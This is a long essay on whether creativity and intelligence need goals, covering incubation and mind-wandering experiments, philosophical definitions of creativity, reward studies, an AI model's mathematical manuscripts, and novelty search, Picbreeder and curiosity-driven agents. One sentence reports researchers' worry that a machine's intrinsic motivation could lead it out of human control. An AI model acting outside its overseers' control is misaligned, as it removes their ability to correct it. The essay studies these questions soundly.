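Henri Poincaré had a similar experience. *Propensity or diversity?* recounts how a trip made him forget the mathematics he had been working on, and how he suddenly saw a way to connect it with a remote branch of the subject. Psychologists call the benefit of leaving a problem and coming back to it an incubation effect, and they disagree about its cause.

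One explanation is that unconscious work on the problem continues during the break. If so, a break should help even people who were not on the wrong track and found no hints, but it should help less if they spend it on something that needs the same mental resources. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) describes some evidence for this last prediction. Gilhooly and colleagues found that verbal tasks during a break helped people more with spatial problems than with verbal ones, while spatial tasks helped more with verbal problems.

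A break might also help people forget a wrong approach. Perhaps the mathematician had spent the morning trying to shorten the wrong half of the proof, and that idea faded during an evening away from it. If so, breaks should help most when people are stuck, and almost any distraction should work. A distraction that resembles the problem should be especially good at making people forget the wrong approach, but Gilhooly and colleagues found the opposite. Still, people solve more word puzzles when experimenters get them to forget misleading answers, so forgetting probably accounts for some of the benefit of breaks.

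Or a chance cue may have prompted the solution. She might have passed two men unloading a van from the back, which gave her the idea of dealing with the last item in the schedule first. If so, a break in a busy street should help more than one in an empty room, and people's solutions should tend to resemble things they have just come across. Wandering thoughts might also supply cues. Gilhooly, in *Response*, suggests that wandering could redistribute activation among the contents of long-term memory, so that new links are available when the person returns to the problem.

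People may also secretly spend part of the break deliberately thinking about the problem, in which case they haven't really had a break from it.

### Bricks, digits and folded laundry

Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, ran the experiment that made mind-wandering famous as a source of ideas. They asked 145 students to list unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick, with two minutes for each of two objects. What happened next depended on the group:

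- Some students spent 12 minutes on an easy task, watching digits appear on a screen and saying whether the occasional coloured one was odd or even.
- Others spent 12 minutes on a harder version. When a coloured question mark appeared, they had to say whether the digit before it was odd or even, so they had to keep each digit in mind.
- Others sat quietly for 12 minutes.
- The rest had no break.

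The students then listed uses for the same two objects again and for two new ones, scoring points for uses that were rare in the whole sample. On the old objects, those who had done the easy task improved more than each of the other groups. On the new objects, the groups did not differ reliably, so the easy task had not simply made students more inventive in general.

The students with the easy task also reported more mind-wandering than those with the harder one, 2.47 against 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not report thinking about the objects any more often. If they remembered their thoughts correctly, this counts against the idea that they were secretly working on new uses during the task. These reports are weaker evidence that mind-wandering produced the new uses, because the easy task also made fewer demands on memory, which might have helped for some other reason. Students who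 sat quietly were presumably free to let their minds wander, yet they improved no more than those who had no break.

If breaks help because the mind wanders, people whose minds wander more during a break should do better after it. Smeekens and Kane (2016), in *Working memory capacity, mind wandering, and creative cognition*, tested this in three studies by interrupting people during the break to ask what they were thinking about. Off-task thought did not predict how creative their later answers were, although scores on a questionnaire about daydreaming in general predicted it weakly. FORRT's *Inspired by Distraction* page, which tracks attempts to repeat the 2012 experiment, lists one, by Murray and colleagues (2024). In two studies with 443 people, they found no evidence that mind wandering during a break helps with this kind of creativity.

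Du and colleagues distinguished mind wandering that people are aware of from mind wandering that they aren't. Their 85 participants listed unusual uses for objects and worked on puzzles where they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water". After trying both kinds of problem, they spent about 15 minutes on an easy matching task, during which the researchers occasionally asked what they were thinking about. Then they tried the old problems again, along with some new ones.

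They came up with more uses after the break, especially for the old objects, but neither kind of wandering predicted how much they improved. On the word puzzles, the only benefit appeared on the two easiest old ones, where people who had been aware of more wandering improved more. The correlation was 0.39, so wandering accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in improvement. People who had wandered more without being aware of it improved less on new puzzles of middling difficulty. Du and colleagues checked many such correlations, so one or two may be flukes, and two easy puzzles give only a rough measure of improvement. The study also had no group without a break, so practice may explain some of the general improvement.

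Irving told the University of Virginia that the failures came from earlier studies measuring distraction instead of mind wandering, and using laboratory tasks unlike anything in daily life. People stuck on a problem take a shower or go for a walk, which keeps them moderately occupied, rather than doing something completely dull.

So in *The Shower Effect*, Irving, McGrath and colleagues (2024) replaced the digits with three-minute videos. Participants listed uses for a brick or a paperclip, then watched either two men folding laundry or the restaurant scene from *When Harry Met Sally*. Afterwards they listed more uses and reported how freely their thoughts had moved from topic to topic during the video. People whose minds had wandered more had more ideas, but only if they had watched the film scene. The first experiment had 222 participants and the second had 118, according to The Independent's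 *Scientists discover why we have our best ideas in the shower*. ScienceAlert adds that in the second experiment, people who knew they would return to the task had more ideas during the laundry video, but less creative ones. They were probably still working on the task while they watched.

The researchers controlled which video people watched but not how much their minds wandered, so the result is still a correlation. People who are full of ideas may also have minds that wander, but that should have produced a link with both videos. The difference between the videos is therefore some evidence that wandering itself helps in the right conditions. The evidence would be more convincing if another team found the same thing.

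Other recent results are similarly mixed. A preregistered study by McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, found that people whose minds wandered more during a break improved more at writing stories. In *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought*, Preiss, Grau and colleagues (2026) gave five creativity tests to 405 Chilean pupils, and those who daydreamed more often did better on four of them. This result is about the pupils' general tendency to daydream, so it doesn't show whether a particular daydream helped them. Timing may also matter, since Palhares, Branco and Gonçalves (2026) cite earlier evidence that mind wandering during a creative task leads to fewer and less original answers.

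### Choosing a car without thinking about it

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when they leave them to unconscious thought. In one experiment they gave people 12 facts about each of four imaginary cars. The best car had nine favourable facts and the worst had three. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes while others solved anagrams, and the anagram solvers chose the best car more often. Dijksterhuis's explanation was that conscious thought can deal with only a few facts at a time, whereas unconscious thought can weigh all 48.

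Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested the claim in 2015 with 399 people, under the conditions supposed to favour it most. They found no advantage for distracted people. They also pooled the earlier experiments and found that the reported advantages came from small studies, which are more likely to produce an impressive result by luck.

Even if the advantage had been real, it would not have been an example of goalless intelligence. The anagram solvers knew they would have to choose a car, so any unconscious weighing of the facts would have had the goal of finding the best one.

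### What a good idea tells us about where it came from

The mathematician's clever idea isn't enough to show that undirected thinking can be intelligent, even if nothing was directing her thoughts when she had it. Some philosophers make spontaneity a condition of creativity, but a spontaneous idea can be bad. She will also remember the walk on which she shortened a proof better than the hundreds on which she didn't, so she may overestimate how often undirected thinking produces good ideas.

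Suppose that stray thoughts about her work occur to her 1,000 times a year, and that each independently has one chance in 500 of being useful. The chance that at least one of them will be useful is

1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 0.86

so she can expect a good idea in most years from a process that fails 499 times out of 500. Coelho Mollo's phrase "often enough" is meant to exclude this kind of success. To show that her wandering was intelligent, we would need to know how often it produces useful ideas, and whether she would do as well by opening her old notebooks at random. The quiz experiment showed that wandering thoughts favour topics that matter to the thinker, but a thought can be on the right topic and still be useless.

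Her earlier work also deserves some of the credit. A passer-by whose mind drifted from the same song to the same rain would not have thought of a shorter proof. In the experiment by Baird and colleagues, the easy task helped only with objects that the students had already worked on. Gable and colleagues (2019) found that ideas people had while mind-wandering were more likely to get them past an impasse than ideas they had while working, and people reach an impasse only after trying to solve a problem. But the intelligence can't all have been in the morning's work. The sailor with his tide table used an answer that someone else had worked out, but nobody had worked out this shorter proof before the walk.

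Then she has to check the idea, because many ideas that feel right at night turn out to be wrong in the morning. Poincaré said he verified his after he got home. Checking is directed thinking, so directed thinking came both before and after the wandering. Those two stages can show intelligence even if the wandering between them does not.

Whether that comparison is fair depends on where the idea came from. If the walk merely helped the mathematician forget a wrong approach that was blocking her, that was useful, but forgetting isn't intelligent. If unconscious work on the proof produced the idea, that work may well have been intelligent. But it would also have had a goal, since it would presumably have taken a different direction if she had needed to prove something else.

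If a passing van suggested the step, and she saw at once that it would work, she is like the child who glanced at the open test booklet. She wasn't looking for anything, yet she saw a connection that most people would have missed. It seems natural to call seeing that connection intelligent, though it may have taken only a second. The drift from the job to the song to the rain was no cleverer than it would have been if the van had driven off a minute earlier and she hadn't thought of the step.

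## Does creativity need a goal?

Someone who wouldn't call the mathematician's walk intelligent might still call the shorter proof creative. Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is new and valuable in some way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), so many of them agree on this that it is known as the standard definition.

The product only has to be new to its maker. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton worked it out for himself. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls such ideas psychologically creative, and calls them historically creative only if nobody had thought of them before. Plenty of people have found that 59 leads to 1111, but the result was new to the mathematician.

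The value condition excludes things like a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but has no value. Some wordings of the condition also imply a goal. Some psychologists require a creative product to be "effective" or "appropriate to the task at hand", and a product has to be effective at something. If an experimenter asks for uses of a brick, "a nutcracker" is a good answer, while "Thursday" is more surprising but isn't a use. Others only require the product to be "worthwhile", which implies no task. A tune can be worth hearing even if the person who hummed it wasn't trying to achieve anything.

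### The torture device that fails

The usual objection to the value condition is that people can be creative in doing harm, for example by inventing new methods of torture. The philosophers Paisley Livingston and Berys Gaut have adjusted the condition to allow for this. Livingston requires only that the product be an effective means to its intended end, whether good or bad. Gaut requires it to be good of its kind, so a method of torture can be creative if it is good as a method of torture.

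Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, think that even this asks too much. They imagine a torturer who devises a new variation on the rack that kills people too quickly, before they have suffered enough. It is a bad method of torture and doesn't serve his end, but he still used creativity in thinking of it. They also give the real examples of Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive mathematics from logic in a system that turned out to contradict itself, and Girolamo Saccheri, who in 1733 published several failed attempts to prove one of Euclid's postulates. Other mathematicians ignored Saccheri's attempts, so they did no good indirectly either, but historians still recognise his creativity.

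They also point out that good and bad ideas often come from the same trait. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus, but he also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that people lived on the cool surface of the Sun. It would be odd to attribute his discovery of Uranus to creativity but his ideas about the Sun to something else.

These examples are convincing evidence that a creative product needn't succeed, but they don't show that its maker needn't have a goal. We can only call the rack a failure by comparing it with what the torturer wanted. Similarly, the player who says yes to the thirteenth banknote has a goal but doesn't achieve it. Even Hills and Bird's own definition includes a small goal. They describe a creative person as someone who tends to have many new ideas, uses the imagination to produce them, and is motivated to carry them through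 to completion. A person can't be motivated to complete something without some notion of what would count as finishing it.

But that last requirement applies to creative people, and perhaps not to each of their ideas. Suppose a train passenger imagines a town where rain falls upwards and people hang their gardens under the eaves. She wasn't trying to come up with an idea, and she does nothing with it. The idea is new and imaginative, so there is some reason to call it creative, even if someone who never did more than this wouldn't count as a creative person.

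Defenders of the value condition often cite Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense". They ask why a random string of letters isn't creative if neither value nor purpose matters. Hills and Bird answer that imagining always means imagining something, so a meaningless string doesn't come from the imagination. If the nonsense has some meaning, they are willing to call it creative to a very small degree. This answer rules out the random letters without appealing to a goal, and it still allows the upside-down rain to count as creative.

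### Aiming at something you can't yet describe

Some philosophers add conditions on how the product came about, and two of these seem to conflict. Maria Kronfeldner argues that a creative idea must be spontaneous, meaning that it arises partly without foresight or intentional control. If the mathematician could have foreseen the new step in full when she started, she would have had nothing left to discover. Gaut agrees, saying that a creative person can't be following an exact plan and must be partly ignorant of the end, the means, or both.

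But Gaut also argues that creative things must come from an agent. A snowflake or a sunset may be new and beautiful, but people don't call it creative unless they believe God made it. Some philosophers add that the agent must have acted intentionally. A snowboarder's tracks may form a lovely pattern when seen from high above, but the pattern isn't creative because she didn't mean to make it. If a creative product must be both intended and beyond the maker's intentional control, it may seem that nothing could qualify.

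The conflict disappears once we separate the product from the test it has to pass. Someone stuck on a crossword may want a seven-letter word for "stubborn" without knowing which word it is. The mathematician similarly has a goal, which is to find a valid proof of the same limit in fewer steps. This goal is specific enough for her to reject a proof with a gap and recognise a good one, even though she doesn't know in advance what the good one will contain.

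Not knowing the outcome of an activity isn't enough to make it creative. Someone doing long multiplication doesn't know the answer until she reaches it, but every step follows a rule. The same is true of the mathematician's number play, since anyone who starts with 59 and keeps adding each number to its reversal will, if they add correctly, reach 1111. If the mathematician was creative that afternoon, it was in thinking of the game or noticing something about the results.

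Often the test becomes clearer during the work. A writer may start out wanting only to write something about her grandmother and learn from the third draft that it is going to be a comedy. By the end she has a real goal that she couldn't have stated when she started.

This still leaves ideas that arrive when the person isn't looking for them. In *The Role of Value in Creative Imagining*, Langkau distinguishes passive creativity, in which an idea emerges spontaneously, from active creativity, in which someone deliberately uses the imagination to get ideas. Active creativity can be guided by values or unguided. For example, a poet might spend ten minutes writing down every word that "salt" brings to mind, such as "sea" or "wound", and only then look for a line in the list. She has a reason for making the list, but she doesn't judge the words as they come to her.

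The new step in the proof was passive in Langkau's sense, so it easily meets the spontaneity condition but less clearly meets the agency condition. Perhaps the agency lay in the mathematician's work before and after that step. That seems right about the proof, but it means that she can intentionally make something creative without intentionally producing its most creative part.

The agency condition is also less secure than the snowflake examples suggest. Most psychologists don't mention it, and Boden has called evolution creative, although it isn't an agent and has no aims.

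### Surprise and optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in a 2008 essay that creativity always needs a goal, no matter how many rules it breaks. People tend to think that creativity breaks rules and that optimisation, the search for the best way to reach a goal, follows them. Yudkowsky thinks creativity and optimisation are compatible because only one kind of surprise is creative.

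Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log₂(p) bits. Suppose an engineer in the age of horses thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that a good vehicle would have a fire inside it. A working car would then have a surprise of about 13.3 bits. A random event with a probability of one in a million is more surprising, at about 19.9 bits, but nobody would call it creative. The engineer also wouldn't be impressed if someone poured petrol into a carriage, lit it and watched it explode.

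On Yudkowsky's account, an idea is creative if it would come late in someone's search but ranks high in quality. For an engineer trying to build a faster carriage, the internal combustion engine might have been the 900th idea and still the best, while setting fire to the seats might have been the 901st and one of the worst. Without some ranking of results from better to worse, neither idea would be more creative than the other. A creative person may change her immediate aim, for instance by arranging a telephone call instead of building a faster carriage, but she is still trying to reach someone.

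One objection comes from play that isn't about winning. In *Finite and Infinite Games*, James Carse contrasted games people play to win with games they play to keep playing. Children playing house can't win, so it is unclear what they would be optimising. One answer is that they can still play better or worse. The game goes better if they share out the good roles and settle their quarrels, and an inventive child may find unexpected ways of doing this.

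But we can judge a game by a standard that the players themselves aren't trying to meet. Suppose a girl announces that the sofa is a hospital for spoons, and the other players are delighted. If she was trying to delight them, she would have suggested something else had they looked bored. If she would have kept bandaging spoons anyway, their delight wasn't her goal, though we can still admire the idea. Yudkowsky's argument is strong evidence that we need a standard to tell creative surprises from other surprises, but much weaker evidence that the person who had the idea was using that standard.

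In some cases the standard may not exist yet. Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, such as wings and a horse. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Arnold Schoenberg changed the rules when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. People who judged his music by the old rules would have found it worse, and some listeners learned what was good about it only by listening to it. Schoenberg had the goal of writing good music, but he had to help work out what "good" meant.

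### Prizes, poems and felt-tip pens

People also disagree about whether creativity must be pursued for its own sake, which is a separate question from whether it needs a goal. Much of the evidence on this comes from experiments on reward.

In the best-known of these, published in 1973, Mark Lepper and colleagues studied 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They told some children beforehand that they could earn a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon by drawing. They surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later, they put the pens out during free play. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time with the pens, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had been surprised with one.

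One study of children who were promised a certificate for drawing mainly measured how much they still wanted to draw afterward, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as finding that the promise of a prize led to less creative drawings. Judges gave lower marks to the drawings made for the certificate, but they were rating overall quality, and a neat drawing of a house can be good without being creative.

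Amabile (1985), in *Motivation and Creativity*, tested creativity more directly. She asked 72 young adults who were active writers to write two short poems. Before the second poem, one group filled in a questionnaire about intrinsic reasons for writing, such as the joy of playing with words. Another filled in one about extrinsic reasons, such as money or impressing people, and a third filled in neither. The groups' first poems were about equally creative, but the extrinsic group's second poems were less creative than those of the other two groups. Nobody had offered these writers a reward, so merely thinking about outside rewards seems to have made their writing less creative, at least for one short poem.

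In 1983, Amabile concluded that intrinsic motivation helps creativity and extrinsic motivation harms it. But in some later experiments, a reward made people more creative after researchers had trained them to concentrate on what they enjoyed about an activity. By 1996, Amabile had revised the principle to say that extrinsic motivation does harm when it is controlling, but can help when it gives people useful information or enables them to do something, particularly if they were already interested. For example, a teacher who pays a pupil to paint the picture the teacher wants is controlling her, but a prize that shows her which of her pictures worked best may encourage her to go on.

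Eisenberger and Rhoades (2001), in *Incremental effects of reward on creativity*, went further and argued that reward can increase creativity directly. They reported five studies:

- In the first two, they repeatedly rewarded schoolchildren for being creative at one task, and the children became more creative at later tasks.
- In the third, they promised college students a reward for creativity, and the students' work became more creative. The task was to think of titles for short stories, and the reward was money.
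- The last two were about employees. Those who expected rewards for good work also made more creative suggestions, and this seemed to be because they were more interested in their jobs (the fourth study) or felt freer to decide things for themselves (the fifth).

The studies of employees fit Amabile's revised principle quite well, because the reward seems to work through interest or a sense of freedom. These studies are only correlational, however, and interesting jobs may be more likely to reward good work. The third study is harder to reconcile with her principle, because nobody had trained the students to think about what they enjoyed.

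It also appears to contradict a 1971 experiment by Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, in which teenagers who expected a reward thought of less creative titles. But the teenagers' reward was for taking part, while the college students' reward was for being creative. Someone who will get the reward whatever she writes may as well use her first idea, but someone who will get it only for an unusual title has a reason to keep thinking. Eisenberger and Cameron's *Detrimental effects of reward*, which analysed a quarter of a century of research, similarly concluded that reward does harm only in narrow conditions that are easy to avoid. Robert Eisenberger co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, giving people creativity as a goal can make them more creative, even if they pursue it for money.

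### Could someone be creative only for the money?

Matthew Kieran's *Creativity, Virtue and the Challenges from Natural Talent, Ill-Being and Immorality* (2014) argues that creativity can be a virtue. For Aristotle, acting virtuously requires choosing the action for its own sake. A man who gives to charity only to impress his friends isn't really being generous. Kieran accepts that people can produce new and valuable things for money or fame, and calls this minimal creativity. Exemplary creativity, he argues, requires the person to be moved by the value of creativity itself. He cites Amabile's research in support, and thinks intrinsic motivation protects people from pressures that would otherwise make them less creative. A novelist who writes only for praise, for example, may start repeating herself as soon as readers praise one kind of book.

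Gaut replies with examples of people who seem to have had other motives. James Watson and Francis Crick wanted to beat Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA, and Picasso and Matisse spurred each other on as rivals. Paul MacCready needed prize money to pay off his debts, so he set out to invent a human-powered aircraft. One historian thinks Polish codebreakers got further with the Enigma cipher than the French because they were more afraid of a German invasion.

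These examples don't show that intrinsic motivation was absent. MacCready may have taken up the problem for the money and then become fascinated by wings, and Picasso very likely enjoyed painting too. But Gaut has a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's biography. Amabile's principle is about what tends to help creativity, whereas a virtue requires the right motive by definition. We don't consider the man who gave to impress his friends generous, but if we learned that an artist had made wonderful pictures purely for fame, we would still think making them took creativity, though we might admire her less.

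Kieran can answer that he was only talking about exemplary creativity. Gaut thinks this concedes the point, because there is no second kind of generosity that doesn't require the right motive. Gaut seems to be right that creativity as such doesn't have to be pursued for its own sake. People who pursue it that way may still be especially admirable, as Kieran believes, but the experiments can't establish that. They measured whether people enjoyed writing or drawing, and someone can love drawing horses for its own sake without caring whether her horses are creative.

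### Solving other people's problems

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The results included solutions or progress on 372 problems, or about one in 11, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is out of practical reach. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

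Under the standard definition, that construction is creative because it is new and serves its purpose in the proof. It also fits Gaut's idea of working without an exact plan, because the problem specified what to prove, but nobody had told the model to invent this construction or how to do it. A person can assign a problem without assigning the idea that solves it, just as the shipping company commissioned a proof without knowing what the mathematician would put in it.

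So a system doesn't have to choose its own problems to produce creative work. We can learn little from the result about creativity without a goal, though, because each problem came with one. Nor can we tell whether the model would have found anything worth working on if OpenAI had let it choose. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld thought that formulating a problem was often more essential than solving it. Solving a problem can also involve formulating questions, since someone working on a long proof has to keep deciding which smaller ones to ask, but those questions can all serve a problem that somebody else set.

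Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that AI agents can do something creative without being creative. They granted that agents produce new, valuable and surprising things by combining ideas or exploring within existing rules, but argued that agents could not achieve what Boden calls transformational creativity, because a language model predicts likely text from what people have already written.

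This part of their argument was weak even before October. A model that predicts one token at a time can still produce a long sequence that nobody has written before, and they accepted that further training could push a model away from human habits. Moshkovitz's judgement is now evidence that models can do more than rearrange familiar parts. It is less clear whether the construction is transformational in Boden's sense, because it may be an extraordinary discovery within the existing rules of mathematics. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that nobody may ever find a reliable test for the difference. They give a new non-Euclidean geometry as one example of a transformational result.

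Franceschelli and Musolesi have other reasons for not calling the agents themselves creative: agents don't keep learning from what they have made, they lack personalities and intentions of their own, and they work on problems that come from outside rather than from intrinsic motivation. The last reason faces the same difficulty as Kieran's view. If MacCready could have been creative while working only for the money, then a machine can be creative without being interested in the task, though perhaps not in the way Kieran most admires. They also doubt that people should want to build machines with real intrinsic motivation, since what a machine enjoyed might be useless to us or might lead it out of our control.

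In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton examine where a machine's goals come from. They imagine The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, answering an interviewer's questions truthfully. It would say that it painted a portrait in a certain way because it had been reading a newspaper article, which it used to simulate a mood. It read the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and the programmer did that to give it an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. The reasons all lead back to what its designers wanted rather than to any goal of its own.

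They conclude that a machine that is creative in its own right must have its own goals. Giving it built-in curiosity may not be enough, because a designer chose that too. They propose starting with a system much simpler than an artist, one that must keep acting to avoid ceasing to exist, as living things do. What happens around such a system matters to it whether or not a designer cares. On this view, even very simple organisms are minimally creative when they find new ways to survive.

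The interview shows well how little of The Painting Fool's behaviour comes from aims of its own. But where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. The mathematician's delight in numbers may come from evolution, and her interest in proofs from a good teacher, yet both are hers now. The Painting Fool, however, seems to show no sign that it would protect or revise its aim, or look for another way to achieve it if the newspaper didn't arrive.

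It is also unclear how the goal of staying alive could lead to painting portraits. Guckelsberger and colleagues leave that question to later research and accept that their conditions may not be sufficient. A machine that painted only because painting helped it survive would have a goal of its own, but it wouldn't be painting for the sake of painting.

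## Can a machine be built to explore for its own sake?

An engineer could design a machine to pursue something other than survival. Since about 1990, some engineers have given machines no task and rewarded them for finding things that are new, surprising or learnable.

### Rewarding whatever is different

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced one of the simplest methods, called novelty search. It is a kind of artificial evolution. A program creates a population of candidates, such as small neural networks that each steer a robot, and gives every candidate a score. It makes slightly altered copies of the highest scorers and repeats this for many generations. Normally the score measures how close a candidate has come to a target. In novelty search it measures how far the candidate's behaviour differs from what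 others have done:

1. The program describes each candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these might be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier ones.
3. It averages the distances to those neighbours to get the novelty score.
4. It breeds from the highest scorers, and adds a behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.

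The score of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours.

Suppose the exit of a maze is at the point (10, 0), behind a wall, and three earlier robots have got stuck in front of that wall at (8, 0), (8, 1) and (9, 0). Let k be 2, use squared distances for novelty, and put any behaviour that scores above 6 in the archive. To keep the sums short, compare new robots only with the archive. Four more robots now finish, one after another:

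| Robot stops at | Distance to exit | Squared distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 1.4 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (0, 6) | 11.7 | 89 and 100 | 94.5 |
| (0, 7) | 12.2 | 1 and 100 | 50.5 |
| (1, 6) | 10.8 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |

The robot at (9, 1) is closest to the exit but gets the lowest score because it did much the same as earlier robots. The robot at (0, 6) gets the highest score, even though it went the wrong way. After two more robots, stopping in that corner is no longer new.

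### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared novelty search with selection by distance to the exit and with random selection. They tested robots in a medium maze, a hard maze, and the hard maze with two outer walls removed. The robots could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Each run could try up to 250,000 robots and succeeded if one stopped close enough to the exit.

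| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Distance to exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

Even in the medium maze, selection by distance needed about three times as many robots as novelty search, 56,334 on average against 18,274.

Selection by distance fails in the hard maze because some dead ends come close to the exit. Robots that drive into one of them get high scores, so their descendants fill the next generation. To get out, a robot has to move away from the exit, which lowers its score. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that this kind of selection therefore discards the robots whose descendants might have got through. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger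 trap, which tightens when you pull and loosens only if you first push your fingers together.

Novelty search escapes dead ends because a robot that stops where many others have stopped scores badly, however near the exit it is. Once robots have tried all the easy places to stop, the only way to score well is to get further through the maze. The method also worked for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the program selected for distance walked. At first, robots were rewarded for falling over in new ways, but eventually few new ways to fall remained.

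The exit still played some part in the search. The program had to check whether each robot had reached it to determine when to stop. Lehman and Stanley also chose to describe each robot by where it finished, which suits a task about reaching a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots that finished in different places but equally far from the exit now counted as doing the same thing.

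Removing two outer walls hurt performance even more. A robot could now wander off into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. In the enclosed maze, novelty search did about as well as before when the description of each robot grew from two numbers to 400, so the number of possible behaviours was not the whole problem. Novelty search fails when new things are easy to produce and most of them are useless. A program that looked for new sums would have the same problem, because it could always make the numbers longer.

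Novelty search can also fail in many runs of a harder maze, even with the walls in place. In the most difficult maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it found the exit in 48 of 100 runs, while selection by distance never found it.

### Breeding pictures with no target

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, left people to judge which new images were worth keeping. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones she liked, and the program bred new images from them. Each image came from a small neural network that computed the colour or brightness of a point from its position, and breeding altered the network. Users could publish an image for others to carry on breeding, as Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* (2011). By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published images, and 88 per cent of them descended from another published image.

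One of the best-known images is a skull, which took 74 generations to breed. Its ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who picked them were not trying to breed a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then made the skull a target. They used the same breeding program, but instead of a person choosing the images, a formula scored each one by its resemblance to the skull. In 20 runs of 30,000 generations each, the program never produced the skull. It also failed every time with a butterfly, and succeeded in one of 20 runs with an eye that a user had originally bred in 12 generations.

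The comparison is less fair than it looks because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from images that had already turned up. Someone who deals a hand of cards and then tries to deal the same hand again will fail too. They accept that Picbreeder produced the skull only once, but reply that the important measure is how regularly the site produced interesting images of some kind. This is a good reason to search without a target when almost any interesting result will do, but not when you need a specific image. They also replaced human judgement with a formula, so the absence of a target was not the only difference, although they say that even people who try to breed the skull again from scratch find it virtually impossible.

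*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the Picbreeder network that draws the skull with a second network trained to draw the same picture by the conventional method, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its error. The two pictures look the same, but the networks draw them differently. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the face depend on the same parts, and changing the strength of a single connection may open the mouth or make the skull wink. The conventionally trained network uses a patchwork of separate parts for the two sides, and changing a connection distorts the picture.

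Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation "unified" and "factored", and the second "fractured" and "entangled". They compare the second to a program full of copied code, where a programmer must make the same correction in many places. They suggest that the order of discovery explains the difference. Picbreeder's users had settled on a symmetrical pattern long before it looked like a face, so the skull developed from a pattern that was already symmetrical, while conventional training optimised directly for the finished picture.

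Orderly networks also seem easier to build on. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained both kinds of network to open and close the skull's mouth, using only part of the picture. After 30 rounds, the rest of the Picbreeder network's skull was intact, while the other network's had visibly decayed. But both kinds deteriorated badly when the change was an X painted across one side of the face, which doesn't fit the way the network builds a skull.

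The networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues don't know how much of the tidiness comes from having no target and how much from the breeding program, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds to them. They also leave open whether conventional training could produce tidy networks if used to look for novelty.

Picbreeder was not a machine that explored for its own sake either. The project as a whole had no target, but at each step a user was looking for a picture she liked. If anything explored for its own sake, it was the users. To replace them, an engineer has to give the machine its own measure of what is worth looking at.

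### Paying for surprise

The obvious measure is surprise. A curious agent of this kind has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake:

reward = (what it predicted − what it observed)²

added up over all the features of the observation. Places the agent knows well earn it almost nothing, so it does better to go somewhere else.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents never received the game's score during training, yet in at least 70 per cent of the Atari games they scored more than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, a player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. Each broken brick makes the pattern less familiar, so an agent rewarded for surprises learns to break more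 bricks. It also learns to avoid losing its last life, because the game would then restart from an opening it can already predict.

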